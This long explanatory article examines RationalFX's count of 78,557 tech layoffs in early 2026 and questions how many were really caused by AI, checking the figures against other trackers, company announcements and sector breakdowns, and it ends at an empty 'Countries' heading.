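# The 78,557 tech layoffs of early 2026 and the dispute over how many AI caused

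## What was reported in April 2026

In early April 2026 the business magazine Nikkei Asia reported that technology companies around the world had laid off 78,557 workers between January 1 and April 1. The count came from RationalFX, a British currency firm. RationalFX linked 37,638 of the layoffs, or 47.9%, to "AI implementation and workflow automation", and it attributed 76.7% of the total to the United States. Other outlets repeated the numbers within days. The dispute since then has been over how many of those 37,638 people lost their jobs because of AI, and in what sense AI was the cause.

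The claim that AI caused the cuts became much stronger as the story spread. RationalFX had attributed the 37,638 cuts "directly or indirectly" to AI, in a release that the African technology site ITEdgeNews (2026) printed almost whole. The Vietnamese site Index.vn (2026) kept both adverbs. TweakTown, a hardware site, dropped "indirectly" and wrote that the job losses were "directly linked" to AI. On April 8 Tom's Hardware, in *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026), attributed them to a "reduced need for human workers". The Ukrainian site dev.ua, in *In the first three months of 2026, almost 80,000 IT workers lost...* (2026), took its figures from Tom's Hardware rather than Nikkei Asia and wrote that half of the workers had lost their jobs "due to AI".

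The earliest reports already included doubts about AI's role. The Nikkei Asia article began with the remark that AI's true impact on employment was yet to be felt, according to the news digest Ben's Bites in *RationalFX*, and the reporter quoted an executive who doubted that productivity gains lay behind the cuts. RationalFX wrote that companies' framing of their layoffs as a shift to AI was "becoming harder to take entirely at face value". It also passed on a prediction that firms would quietly refill many of the jobs, often offshore and at lower pay. TechRadar, in *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026), suggested instead that the AI share might be too low, since many companies cite only cost-cutting.

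RationalFX counted 59,510 cuts at 54 American companies, which is 75.8% of the 78,557 total, but it published the share as 76.7%. The share is based on where the companies have their headquarters, and some of the affected workers lived outside the United States, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the positions were located there.

### RationalFX and its counts

Journalists who have used RationalFX's numbers describe the firm differently. LeadDev called it a foreign exchange comparison site in *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026). ChannelNews called it a "personal finance and trading education platform" in *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable Tech Sector* (2026), and The Manila Times called it a London-based foreign exchange and financial research firm in *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026).

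An older company also traded as RationalFX. It was a currency and payments business in Canary Wharf, founded by Rajesh Agrawal, a former deputy mayor of London (City AM, *Funds not protected as Canary Wharf firm RationalFX goes under*). Its directors concluded that it was insolvent, and on November 29, 2023, it entered special administration, a form of insolvency for payment firms, according to the FCA, the British financial regulator (*Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration*). About 46% of its business had come from the European Union before Brexit, and some customers had stopped settling their currency contracts, according to the High Court judgment *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* (Mellor, 2025). The court was still ruling on how to return customers' money in July 2025, by which time RationalFX was already publishing layoff counts.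 It is unclear who operates under the name now.

The count came from RationalFX, a commercial finance site, not from a statistical office or a labor research group. That does not make the count wrong. RationalFX added up figures that others had gathered. It lets anyone reuse its data in return for a credit and a link, which bring a site like this attention and visitors.

The April release was one of a series by RationalFX. Business Today had carried the firm's count of 2024 layoffs as *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025). In June 2025, RationalFX analyst Alan Cohen published a count for the first months of that year in *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (Cohen, 2025). IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) gives an autumn update, and Digital Journal's *AI-related tech job cuts reach almost 30% of all global tech layoffs* (2026) gives the full-year total.

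| Published | Period covered | Layoffs | Linked to AI | AI share | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | January 1 to May 20, 2025 | 90,471 | – | – | Cohen |
| October 2025 | 2025 to October | about 184,000 | 50,184 | 27.3% | IEEE ComSoc |
| January 2026 | all of 2025 | 244,851 | 69,840 | 28.5% | Digital Journal |
| February 2026 | 2026 to February | about 30,700 | – | – | ChannelNews |
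| March 2026 | 2026 to early March | 45,363 | 9,238 | 20.4% | The Manila Times |
| April 2026 | January 1 to April 1, 2026 | 78,557 | 37,638 | 47.9% | ITEdgeNews |

In early March, RationalFX linked one in five layoffs to AI, a lower share than in 2025. Three or four weeks later, it linked almost half. Between the two releases, it added 33,194 layoffs to its total and 28,400 to its AI-linked count. Most of that increase came from the software maker Oracle, which RationalFX said accounted for more than two thirds of all AI-linked cuts.

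RationalFX also projects a yearly total from each count by multiplying the average number of layoffs per day by 365. In June 2025 this gave 235,871, close to the 244,851 it eventually recorded. The method is unreliable when one employer dominates a short period. The projection was 264,730 based on the March 2026 count and 318,592 based on the April count. At the April pace, the total would have reached about 258,000 by October 23. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) put the number of affected workers at about 196,000 on that date, although counts from different compilers are only roughly comparable.

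### Trackers, notices and announced cuts

Much of RationalFX's material came from layoff trackers, which are public lists that add up job cuts from news reports, company statements and official notices. In late March 2026, the tracker run by TrueUp, a job search platform, showed 171 layoff events affecting 59,121 workers since January, according to International Business Times UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026). Another tracker is Layoffs.fyi, whose creator, Roger Lee, has followed tech layoffs since 2020.

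Layoff trackers can report very different totals for the same year. TrueUp listed 245,953 laid-off workers for 2025, and RationalFX's total was almost the same. Layoffs.fyi listed 122,549 at 257 companies, according to Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026) in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*. Comparisons between years are therefore more reliable when they use a single tracker.

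RationalFX also drew on notices required by the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a 1988 U.S. law. *Plant Closings and Layoffs*, from the U.S. Department of Labor, explains that most employers with 100 or more employees must give 60 calendar days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice goes to the workers or their union, a state office for displaced workers and local government, according to the department's fact sheet, *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* describes exceptions, such as for business circumstances that an employer could not foresee.

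On August 10, 2026, for example, *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (International Business Times UK) reported that the software company was cutting 133 jobs in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue. The cuts took effect on October 5. A tracker that added them on the day of the report would have shown the loss eight weeks before the jobs ended.

A company may finish an announced job cut much later or not at all, and larger programs can take years. PayPal's plan to shed about 4,760 employees covers three years, as Compare the Cloud noted in *Nearly 77,000 tech job cuts in 2026 traced directly to AI restructuring* (2026). The chipmaker STMicroelectronics announced in 2025 that it would lay off 3,000 workers by 2027, a plan Cohen discussed in his June 2025 report on that year's layoffs. TrueUp's total includes people "either laid off or part of announced cuts", in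 the words of CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). The phrase "have lost their jobs", which RationalFX and several outlets used for the 78,557, is therefore too strong for at least some of them.

Headcount, the number of people a company employs on a given date, can fall without layoffs. It drops when people resign and the company does not replace them, or when it sells a division. It also rises with every new hire, so a company can lay off thousands and end the year larger than it began. Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025* (2026), citing a Network World article, reports that Intel's headcount fell from 109,000 at the end of 2024 to around 75,000 a year later. That drop is close to RationalFX's figure of 33,900 layoffs at Intel. In April 2026, Meta said it would cut about 8,000 jobs and close 6,000 open roles. Closing the open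 roles does not lay anyone off or change headcount, but it leaves 6,000 fewer openings for people looking for a job.

### From the hiring boom to early 2026

The cuts of early 2026 came four years into a correction. Tech companies hired heavily from late 2020 through 2021 to meet demand as the pandemic pushed work, shopping and social life online. Low American interest rates also made it cheap to raise money and expand. Lee told Helhoski and VanderKnyff that both conditions reversed in early 2022. Startups made most of the early layoffs, and the big companies followed in late 2022 and early 2023. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Apple together added nearly a million employees during the pandemic and announced more than 100,000 layoffs from 2022 on, according to figures that dev.ua credits to Layoffs.fyi.

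RationalFX estimates that tech layoffs peaked at 430,000 in 2023, then fell to about 281,000 in 2024 and 244,851 in 2025. In June 2025, Cohen thought the year might end with the fewest cuts since 2021.

The explanation for layoffs changed in 2025. RationalFX linked 69,840 of that year's layoffs, or 28.5%, to AI and the restructuring that went with it. Amazon accounted for 14,000 of these, Tata Consultancy Services for 12,000 and Accenture for 11,000. RationalFX's Cohen acknowledged high interest rates, trade restrictions and geopolitical uncertainty, but called the adoption of automation and AI "the dominant force behind last year's job cuts". That claim does not follow from the count, because RationalFX had not linked the other 71.5% of the cuts to AI.

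The decline ended in the first quarter of 2026. Layoffs.fyi, which gives the longest comparison using a single method, showed 167,674 layoffs in the first quarter of 2023, 57,269 in the same quarter of 2024 and 29,845 in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, TechRadar reported 70,474 from the same site, and Salesforce Ben, in *Tech Layoffs on Track to Hit 1M Since 2022* (2026), reported 71,447. Both figures are more than double the count a year earlier, though less than half the count for early 2023. The rise that Nikkei Asia reported therefore does not depend on RationalFX's data.

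Layoffs.fyi's quarterly totals do not show why companies were cutting jobs again, and people have explained the AI-linked cuts in three ways. The first explanation, displacement, is that AI had taken over work that employees used to do, so companies needed fewer of them. The second is that companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. The third is that companies cut staff to pay for AI, above all for data centers and chips, or because they expected AI to do the work later.

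## How the tally was made and how it assigned cuts to AI

RationalFX built its tally of 78,557 layoffs from WARN notices, the layoff trackers TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, and the technology news site TechCrunch. It counted cuts that companies announced between January and March, according to the release that ITEdgeNews printed.

These sources overlap heavily. Suppose a company announces 1,000 cuts worldwide, including 300 in California. TechCrunch reports the announcement, both trackers record it, and the company files a WARN notice for the 300. Adding up the four sources would count the 300 California workers four times and the other 700 three times.

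RationalFX did not explain in its releases how it removed duplicates, but judging by its figures, it seems to have caught the large ones. In March it counted 16,590 layoffs at companies with headquarters in Seattle, The Manila Times reported. Amazon's cut of 16,000 accounts for all but 590 of these, so RationalFX probably did not add Amazon's WARN notices to the company-wide figure. In mid-February RationalFX put planned cuts at the payments company Block at about 1,100, according to TechNode Global (2026). Block then announced 4,000 cuts, and RationalFX's later lists show 4,000 for the company, not the combined 5,100.

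Sherman (2026), in *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026*, gave RationalFX's March number for Oracle as 254. In April it was 25,254, exactly 25,000 more. RationalFX seems to have kept the 254 and added a round estimate for the cuts that began at the end of March. If the estimate covered everything Oracle had cut that year, RationalFX counted 254 people twice, which would barely change the total, but a wrong estimate would change it a great deal. Oracle had still not released a total by April 2, according to the *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), a monthly count of job cuts published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs.

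### The rule for an AI link

The releases that outlets reprinted contain no rule for deciding which cuts to link to AI. In April RationalFX referred readers to a full report for its methodology and to a dataset on Google Drive, but the outlets that published the numbers quoted no rule from either. A usable rule would have to specify whether AI must already be doing the work or whether it is enough that the employer mentions AI, and how to treat companies that give several reasons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas avoids part of the problem by sorting cuts by the reason the employer gives.

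RationalFX's wording changed from one release to the next. In February it wrote of "confirmed" AI-related cuts. In March it counted layoffs linked "directly" to AI adoption, automation or the restructuring that went with them, and in April it wrote "directly or indirectly". RationalFX may have loosened its rule during the quarter, although its January report on 2025 was already broad, covering jobs lost to "company restructuring and the expanding use of AI", according to African Eye Report's *2025's AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026).

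RationalFX's AI list includes companies whose cuts were linked to AI in different ways. Sherman reported that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the company's cuts to AI tools that could handle tasks that once needed large teams. Pinterest cut 15% of its staff in what RationalFX called a strategic pivot toward AI. RationalFX described Oracle's cuts as "entirely AI-driven" because Oracle was moving resources into automation and AI infrastructure. The tally counts each job lost at Block or Oracle as one AI-linked cut, although Dorsey's explanation was that AI could do the work and RationalFX's explanation for Oracle was a shift in spending.

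RationalFX also treated similar cuts differently:

- **Amazon.** RationalFX linked all 14,000 of Amazon's October 2025 cuts to AI. It did not do so for the 16,000 that Amazon announced three months later. Oracle accounts for 25,254 of the 37,638 AI-linked cuts in the April tally, which leaves 12,384 for everyone else, so Amazon's 16,000 cannot be among them.
- **ASML.** In February RationalFX attributed the cuts in Sweden and the Netherlands mainly to cost-cutting and "AI implementation", according to TechNode Global. Yet its worldwide AI count was then 1,430, fewer than the 1,700 cuts at the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML alone.
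- **Telstra.** The Australian telecommunications company's 650 cuts were already in the March total. They were not in the March AI count, because the companies that Sherman listed account for all but 40 of its 9,238 layoffs. In April RationalFX wrote that every Australian layoff in its data, including Telstra's 650, was tied to AI.

RationalFX reclassified Telstra's cuts as AI-linked, although Telstra had made no new layoffs. RationalFX may have learned more about the cuts, but it did not explain the change in its release.

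### How the AI share rose from 4.7% to 47.9%

In mid-February RationalFX linked 1,430 of 30,700 layoffs, or 4.7%, to AI. The share rose to 20.4% in the March 9 report and 47.9% by April 1. Five companies account for nine tenths of the additional AI-linked cuts, so the increase was not spread widely across the industry.

Four of them account for the first jump: Block (4,000), the logistics software maker WiseTech Global (2,000), the home design platform Livspace (1,000) and eBay (800). Together they cut 7,800 jobs, and RationalFX's AI count rose by 7,808 between February and March. None of the four can have been in the February figure, because Pinterest made up 675 of it and each of the four cut more than the remaining 755.

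The second jump came mostly from Oracle. Its 25,254 layoffs equal 89% of the 28,400 AI-linked cuts that RationalFX added between March 9 and April 1, or 88% after subtracting the 254 it had already counted. Without Oracle, the AI share would have risen only from 19.9% on March 9 to 23.2% on April 1, partly because RationalFX relabeled Telstra's cuts as AI-linked.

RationalFX acknowledged that Oracle heavily skewed the AI figure. Recalculating the share with different treatments of Oracle and Amazon, the two largest entries in the tally, shows the size of the skew.

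| Treatment | AI-linked cuts | All cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As RationalFX published it | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Oracle left out altogether | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23.2% |
| Oracle counted, but not as AI | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |
| Oracle and Amazon both counted as AI | 53,638 | 78,557 | 68.3% |
| Amazon counted as AI, Oracle not | 28,384 | 78,557 | 36.1% |

The AI share of the 78,557 layoffs can range from 15.8% to 68.3%, depending on how Oracle's and Amazon's cuts are labeled. The published 47.9% counts all of Oracle's cuts as AI and none of Amazon's, so it is not a cautious middle estimate. There is good reason to exclude Oracle when estimating how many people AI had already replaced. A count of jobs lost because of AI spending might include Oracle, but then the exclusion of Amazon, which also spends heavily on AI, would need explaining.

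### TradingPlatforms and its nearly identical count

A second British firm published almost the same count about a week later. TradingPlatforms, which HR Dive (2026) called a "broker connection firm", linked 38,088 of 80,117 tech layoffs (47.5%) to AI. In its release, which ITEdgeNews (2026) also printed, the firm names TrueUp, TechCrunch and state WARN filings as sources. By June, it was also using Layoffs.fyi.

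The two firms' figures match in detail. Both reported 25,254 layoffs at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 4,000 at Block. Both also reported 4,450 for Australia, 1,938 for Sweden, 1,196 for Singapore and 1,050 for the United Kingdom; Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026) gives TradingPlatforms' figures for these countries. The firms' releases also have the same structure, each ending with a comment from an in-house analyst, a pointer to a full report and a dataset on Google Drive.

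The resemblance does not establish that the two firms share an owner, staff or a dataset, and neither credits the other in these releases. Using the same trackers would produce many of the same company figures. Even the unusual Oracle number has a partial match elsewhere. A tracker called Skillsyncer had Oracle at 30,254, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026). The 254 evidently circulated more widely, and Skillsyncer's compilers apparently added it to 30,000 instead of 25,000. Still, the two firms' counts are too similar for TradingPlatforms' to serve as independent confirmation of RationalFX's, because if the trackers were wrong about Oracle, both firms would be wrong by the same amount.

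In April TradingPlatforms left Amazon out of its AI figure, as RationalFX did. By July it had included Amazon and linked 90,065 of 160,377 layoffs (56.2%) to AI, 17,094 of them at Amazon, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026). Most of those Amazon layoffs were the 16,000 from January. The article mentions a prediction by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but that is weak evidence about why Amazon made these cuts. If TradingPlatforms had not linked Amazon's cuts to AI, the July share would have been 45.5%, slightly below the April share.

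TradingPlatforms also appears to have relabeled some of Meta's earlier cuts as linked to AI. In April it counted about 2,400 layoffs at Meta and linked 900 of them to AI. In July it linked 10,400 to AI, which equals the original 2,400 plus the 8,000 that Meta announced later in April.

Some of the published breakdowns do not add up. TradingPlatforms attributed 51,076 of the 90,065 AI-linked cuts to the United States, but its figures for Oracle, Amazon and Meta alone come to 53,248. The firm appears to count cuts by where companies are based, since its Australian total of 4,520 is the sum of the cuts at five Australian companies, so employees living abroad probably do not explain the gap. The April figures that Oman Observer published list 65,357 "AI-related" layoffs in the United States. This is far more than the worldwide AI count, so it must be the total for all American tech layoffs, whether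 or not they were linked to AI.

### The analysts' own doubts

Analysts at both firms expressed doubts about what their AI figures meant. In April, RationalFX's Alan Cohen described the 2026 layoffs as "several converging trends being reported under the same headline". One was the correction after the pandemic hiring boom, which Cohen said "was always going to play out". Cohen thought the speed and the framing were new, and saw companies reassessing the value of human labor compared with automated systems, though in many cases those systems were "still far from ready to replace it". Cohen had been less cautious in January, saying that companies were eliminating support, administrative and middle management jobs as AI became more powerful.

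The prediction of quiet rehiring offshore, which RationalFX attributed only to unnamed "analysts", also limits what readers can conclude from the tally. If a company lays off an engineer in California and hires another in India to do the same work, the Californian has lost a job, but AI has not displaced anyone. RationalFX did not estimate how many of the 37,638 cuts would end this way, and its tally counts only layoffs, so later hiring would not change it.

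In April, TradingPlatforms' analyst, Stanislava Savisheva, said companies were cutting jobs "under the banner of AI and automation, but the real driver is efficiency". She said many of the jobs were reappearing offshore or under new titles rather than disappearing. TradingPlatforms counted all 25,254 of Oracle's layoffs as AI-linked, even though it said Oracle was cutting jobs to save money for AI infrastructure, not because AI was replacing workers at scale.

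Savisheva's comments are hard to reconcile. Later in the spring, the analyst said that workers were competing with data centers for money and that there was "no rebound coming that brings these roles back", according to African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K* (2026). The two statements can both be true for the original workers, because jobs that companies are rebuilding offshore may never return to the place they left. But they give quite different impressions of whether the work still needs people.

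By summer, TradingPlatforms was consistently skeptical of blaming the layoffs on AI. A research lead at the firm said in June that most companies did not have AI that could completely replace workers, and that the layoffs looked like "pre-emptive cost cutting measures", HR Dive reported. In July, Savisheva called AI "the default explanation for workforce reductions" and said that many of the layoffs were business decisions, not a direct result of AI replacing people, according to Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026). In August, the analyst argued that investors had stopped punishing layoffs once companies learned to present them as AI strategy, according to ITEdgeNews' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026).

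The July comment accompanied the count that put AI's share at 56.2%, the highest yet. The comment and the figure are compatible if "AI-linked" means only that AI had something to do with the decision, whether as a replacement for workers, an expense or an excuse. In that case, the count includes all three kinds of cuts and can't be used to choose between those explanations.

### The year-end forecast

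RationalFX forecast 318,592 layoffs for 2026 by assuming that the average of the first 90 days, about 873 layoffs a day, would hold all year. Oracle's 25,254 cuts account for about 102,000 of the forecast, which amounts to assuming that Oracle would lay off another 25,000 people in each remaining quarter. Without Oracle, the same method gives about 216,000.

TradingPlatforms used the same arithmetic. Its April forecast of 301,471 scales 80,117 layoffs over 97 days up to a full year, so its figure for "the first three months" ran to April 7. Its July forecast of 290,842 fits 156,975 layoffs over 197 days, or up to July 16, although it described this as a total for the first half of the year. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) gave TradingPlatforms' total as 153,965 on July 2, which supports the July 16 date.

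Later totals fell behind the April forecast. RationalFX's pace would have produced about 172,000 layoffs by July 16, some 15,000 more than TradingPlatforms counted. In August TradingPlatforms' total was just over 163,000, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (a lakh is 100,000). The October total that Gonzales reported was also well short of the forecast pace, even though it came from TrueUp, which had counted more layoffs than RationalFX in the first quarter.

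### First-quarter totals from other compilers

Other compilers' totals for the first quarter range from about 52,000 to about 101,000. The TrueUp figure in the table is inferred from CFO Brew's mid-May report, which gave TrueUp's total as about 135,700, including roughly 18,600 layoffs in April and 16,000 in May. Subtracting those two months leaves about 101,000 for January to March.

| Compiler | First quarter of 2026 | Coverage | Reported by |
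|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX | 78,557 | Tech companies worldwide | ITEdgeNews |
| Layoffs.fyi | 70,474 | Tech companies worldwide | TechRadar |
| TrueUp | about 101,000 | Tech companies worldwide, including cuts not yet completed | CFO Brew |
| Skillsyncer | 98,623 | 143 companies that gave a number of layoffs | Voronoi |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 52,050 | Technology employers based in the United States | Challenger, Gray & Christmas |

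RationalFX's total is 11% higher than Layoffs.fyi's, whereas its total for 2025 was twice as high. The gap probably narrowed because a few very large cuts, which every tracker would notice, made up so much of the quarter. This fits Layoffs.fyi's count of more than 46,000 layoffs in March, more than in any other month up to May, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026).

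TrueUp's total for the quarter rose from 59,121 in late March to roughly 101,000, based on its May figures. Oracle's cuts at the end of March could explain much of the increase. TrueUp may also have added layoffs that came to light later, which RationalFX could not have included because it published at the start of April. Gonzales pointed out that TrueUp counts everyone who loses a job at a technology company, not only people in technical positions. RationalFX also counted layoffs by company, though it called the people in its tally "tech workers".

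Skillsyncer's total would be 5,000 lower if it used RationalFX's figure for Oracle. But the total also leaves out layoffs that companies announced only as a percentage of their staff.

The count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas is the lowest mainly because it covers only employers based in the United States. It also has separate categories for electronics, telecommunications and financial technology, some of which RationalFX included in tech. It counts planned cuts, which can include unfilled jobs, and some of them may never take place, as CME Group (2026) noted.

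RationalFX's figure for American companies, 59,510, is the most comparable to the Challenger, Gray & Christmas total. The two are similar in size but include different cuts. Challenger counted 18,720 technology job cuts in March, fewer than the 25,254 RationalFX counted at Oracle alone, so the March figure cannot include all those Oracle cuts. Without Oracle, RationalFX's American total falls to 34,256, almost 18,000 below Challenger's total.

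The computer maker Dell accounts for a large part of that difference. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a workforce reduction from Dell's annual filing, and it made up most of the March technology total. Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes*, put the reduction at 11,000. Dell is not on RationalFX's list of the ten companies with the most layoffs, where 11,000 would have ranked third, behind Oracle and Amazon. RationalFX may have had a good reason to leave Dell out, because a company's headcount can fall over a year without layoffs. Adding the 11,000 to the tally without attributing them to AI would lower the AI share from 47.9% to 42.0%.

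## Which companies, sectors and countries the cuts came from

Three American companies, Oracle, Amazon and Block, made 57.6% of the layoffs in the tally. The ten largest entries total 58,154 layoffs, or 74.0% of the 78,557. The company figures below come from the RationalFX release that ITEdgeNews printed.

| Company | Based in | Business | Layoffs | Share of total | All linked to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
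| Oracle | United States | Software and cloud computing | 25,254 | 32.1% | Yes |
| Amazon | United States | Online retail and cloud computing | 16,000 | 20.4% | No |
| Block | United States | Payments | 4,000 | 5.1% | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Social media | 2,200 | 2.8% | No |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | Logistics software | 2,000 | 2.5% | Yes |
| ams OSRAM | Austria | Light-emitting chips, sensors and lamps | 2,000 | 2.5% | No |
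| Ericsson | Sweden | Telecom network equipment | 1,900 | 2.4% | No |
| ASML | Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | 1,700 | 2.2% | No |
| Atlassian | Australia | Workplace software | 1,600 | 2.0% | Yes |
| CoverMyMeds | United States | Health software | 1,500 | 1.9% | No |

RationalFX named Oracle, Block, WiseTech and Atlassian as companies with AI-linked cuts, and together they account for 32,854 of the 37,638 AI-linked cuts. The "no" entries in the table are inferred by subtraction. Oracle, Block, the Australian companies and three companies that RationalFX had linked to AI in March (eBay, Pinterest and Livspace) account for all but 1,459 of the AI-linked cuts. Each of the other six companies in the table cut more jobs than that, so none of them can have all its cuts in the AI count. Some of Meta's cuts may still be in it. Meta's total of 2,200 matches the 1,500 layoffs it made in January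 plus the 700 that Quinn reported for March, and TradingPlatforms linked 900 of Meta's cuts to AI.

### The plans at ams OSRAM, Ericsson, ASML and CoverMyMeds

The tally includes 5,600 cuts at three European manufacturers: ams OSRAM, Ericsson and ASML. None of the three gave AI as a reason. All three announced planned cuts, and most of the jobs probably still existed on April 1.

The longest of these plans is a savings program called Simplify, which ams OSRAM (2026) announced in February and which would affect about 2,000 employees, roughly half of them in Europe. The company was selling a sensor business to the chipmaker Infineon for €570 million and a specialty lamp business to Ushio for about €100 million. It wanted to fit its organization and costs to the remaining businesses, reduce its debt, and save an extra €200 million a year by its 2028 fiscal year. The announcement mentioned AI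 only as a source of demand for products such as optical connections inside data centers.

The cuts at ams OSRAM could continue until December 31, 2029, according to *Osram, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), an entry in the database of large restructurings kept by Eurofound, an EU agency. Eurofound also mentions the shrinking market for halogen lamps and a transfer of production from Regensburg, Germany, to Asia. Some of the job losses may not have been new in 2026, since Eurofound has a separate 2025 entry for the closure of a German lamp plant with 270 jobs. In May 2026 the company reported the first savings from its restructuring program.

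On January 15, Ericsson (2026) announced that it might cut about 1,600 positions in Sweden to "improve cost position" and opened negotiations with the unions. The company had been shrinking for three years because of slow spending on 5G networks and U.S. tariffs, according to The Star's *Ericsson plans to shed 1,600 jobs in Sweden* (2026). The 1,600 positions were more than a tenth of its Swedish workforce, and Eurofound's *Ericsson, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected completion date for the cuts.

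RationalFX counted 1,900 job cuts at Ericsson. According to TechNode Global, RationalFX said in February that 1,600 of them were in Sweden but did not explain the other 300. Ericsson had said it would not announce further efficiency measures separately, so it is unlikely to confirm the 300 in a statement.

ASML was growing when it announced its cuts. Its engineers had complained of slow processes, and ASML (2026) proposed assigning most of them to a specific product instead of moving them between projects. This would make some jobs unnecessary, mainly in management, while the company created new engineering jobs. Eurofound's *ASM Lithography (ASML), Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026) also reports that the restructuring was expected to finish at the end of 2026 and was meant to make the company more agile rather than to lower costs. The Dutch union CNV questioned why a company with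 record results and plans to expand needed to cut staff.

ASML's cut of 1,700 jobs is a net figure. Vifflin and Sterling reported for Reuters that ASML planned to remove 3,000 management positions and hire engineers, which implies about 1,300 new jobs. The number of people ASML lays off depends on how many managers move into those jobs.

RationalFX's figure of 1,500 cuts at CoverMyMeds is the hardest to confirm, and its source is unknown. McKesson, the drug distributor that owns the company, said in March that it was "reallocating resources from some legacy services" to newer technology and that some employees would be affected. It did not say how many or give a timetable, according to WOSU's *Columbus-based CoverMyMeds eliminating positions in restructuring* (2026).

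*How many employees work at CoverMyMeds?* (2026), from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that the company had 1,706 employees in March, so 1,500 layoffs would have removed 88% of them. McKesson, however, was describing a long-term strategy for the business, not a closure. The estimate may be too low, since it shows the company shrinking by only 380 people in 2023, when CoverMyMeds laid off more than 800, according to WOSU. Removing the CoverMyMeds entry would lower RationalFX's total by 1.9% and raise the AI share to 48.8%.

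### Dell's 11,000

The dates justify leaving Dell's workforce reduction out of the tally. According to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*, Dell disclosed on March 16 that its headcount had fallen from 108,000 to 97,000 in a year. That year was Dell's 2026 fiscal year, which ended on January 30, 2026, so only its last month overlaps with the tally. Quinn was therefore wrong to describe the drop of 11,000 as cuts made "so far this year".

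Many of Dell's 11,000 job cuts may not have been layoffs. *Dell Shrunk Its Workforce By 10% for the Third Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the company limited outside hiring and did not replace people who left. But Dell also paid some people to leave, and Fortune's *Dell's CFO is using AI agents to run his finance team* (2026) reports $569 million in severance costs.

RationalFX may have missed Dell's layoffs in 2025 as well. Slashdot quotes a list of American companies with large cuts in RationalFX's count for that year. The list includes HP, with 6,000 cuts, but not Dell. Layoff trackers rely heavily on announcements, so they can easily miss a company that shrinks a little at a time.

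### Sectors

TradingPlatforms broke down its own April count of 80,117 layoffs by sector. The release that ITEdgeNews printed lists ten sectors with 68,486 of the layoffs, and the other 11,631 were in smaller sectors.

| Sector | Layoffs | Companies | Share of 80,117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS (software rented over the internet) | 28,390 | 6 | 35.4% |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 18,769 | 6 | 23.4% |
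| Blockchain and crypto | 4,499 | 9 | 5.6% |
| Hardware and electronics | 4,213 | 7 | 5.3% |
| Telecommunications | 2,943 | 3 | 3.7% |
| Social media | 2,897 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Logistics and supply chain | 2,000 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Healthcare technology | 1,641 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Video games | 1,614 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Electric vehicles | 1,520 | 3 | 1.9% |

Most of these totals come largely from a single company, so they are a poor guide to the sector as a whole. Oracle accounts for 89% of the cloud and SaaS layoffs, and Amazon for 85% of those in e-commerce. WiseTech is the only company listed under logistics. CoverMyMeds accounts for 91% of the healthcare technology layoffs if TradingPlatforms used the same figure for it as RationalFX did. The 1,614 video game layoffs, by contrast, were spread over eight companies.

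Some of TradingPlatforms' sector classifications are odd. It put Block under blockchain and crypto, although Block is best known for the payment services Square and Cash App. Without Block's 4,000 cuts, the crypto sector would have 499 layoffs at eight companies and would drop out of the top ten. WiseTech sells software, but TradingPlatforms classified it by its customers' industry. Autodesk, a design software company that cut about 1,000 jobs, cannot be under cloud and SaaS, because Oracle, Atlassian, Salesforce and Workday account for all but 136 of that sector's layoffs.

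Assigning each company to a single sector also hides what its workers did. TradingPlatforms counted all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts as e-commerce, but Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2026: Over 71,000 jobs gone* (2026) reports that they fell on its cloud, retail and advertising divisions. The hardware total depends on a broad definition of tech. ASML and ams OSRAM account for 88% of the hardware cuts, and Eurofound classifies them as manufacturers of special-purpose machinery and lighting equipment, respectively.

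The cuts were less concentrated by August. Cloud and e-commerce made up 58.9% of TradingPlatforms' April count but 36.8% of the 163,427 layoffs that IANS reported on August 8. IT services, which was not among the ten largest sectors in April, ranked third by August with 16,756 layoffs. Most of those were probably at Cognizant, where TradingPlatforms counted 15,000 cuts, according to Compare the Cloud's *Tech Sector Hits 154,000 Layoffs in H1 2026* (2026).

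### Countries

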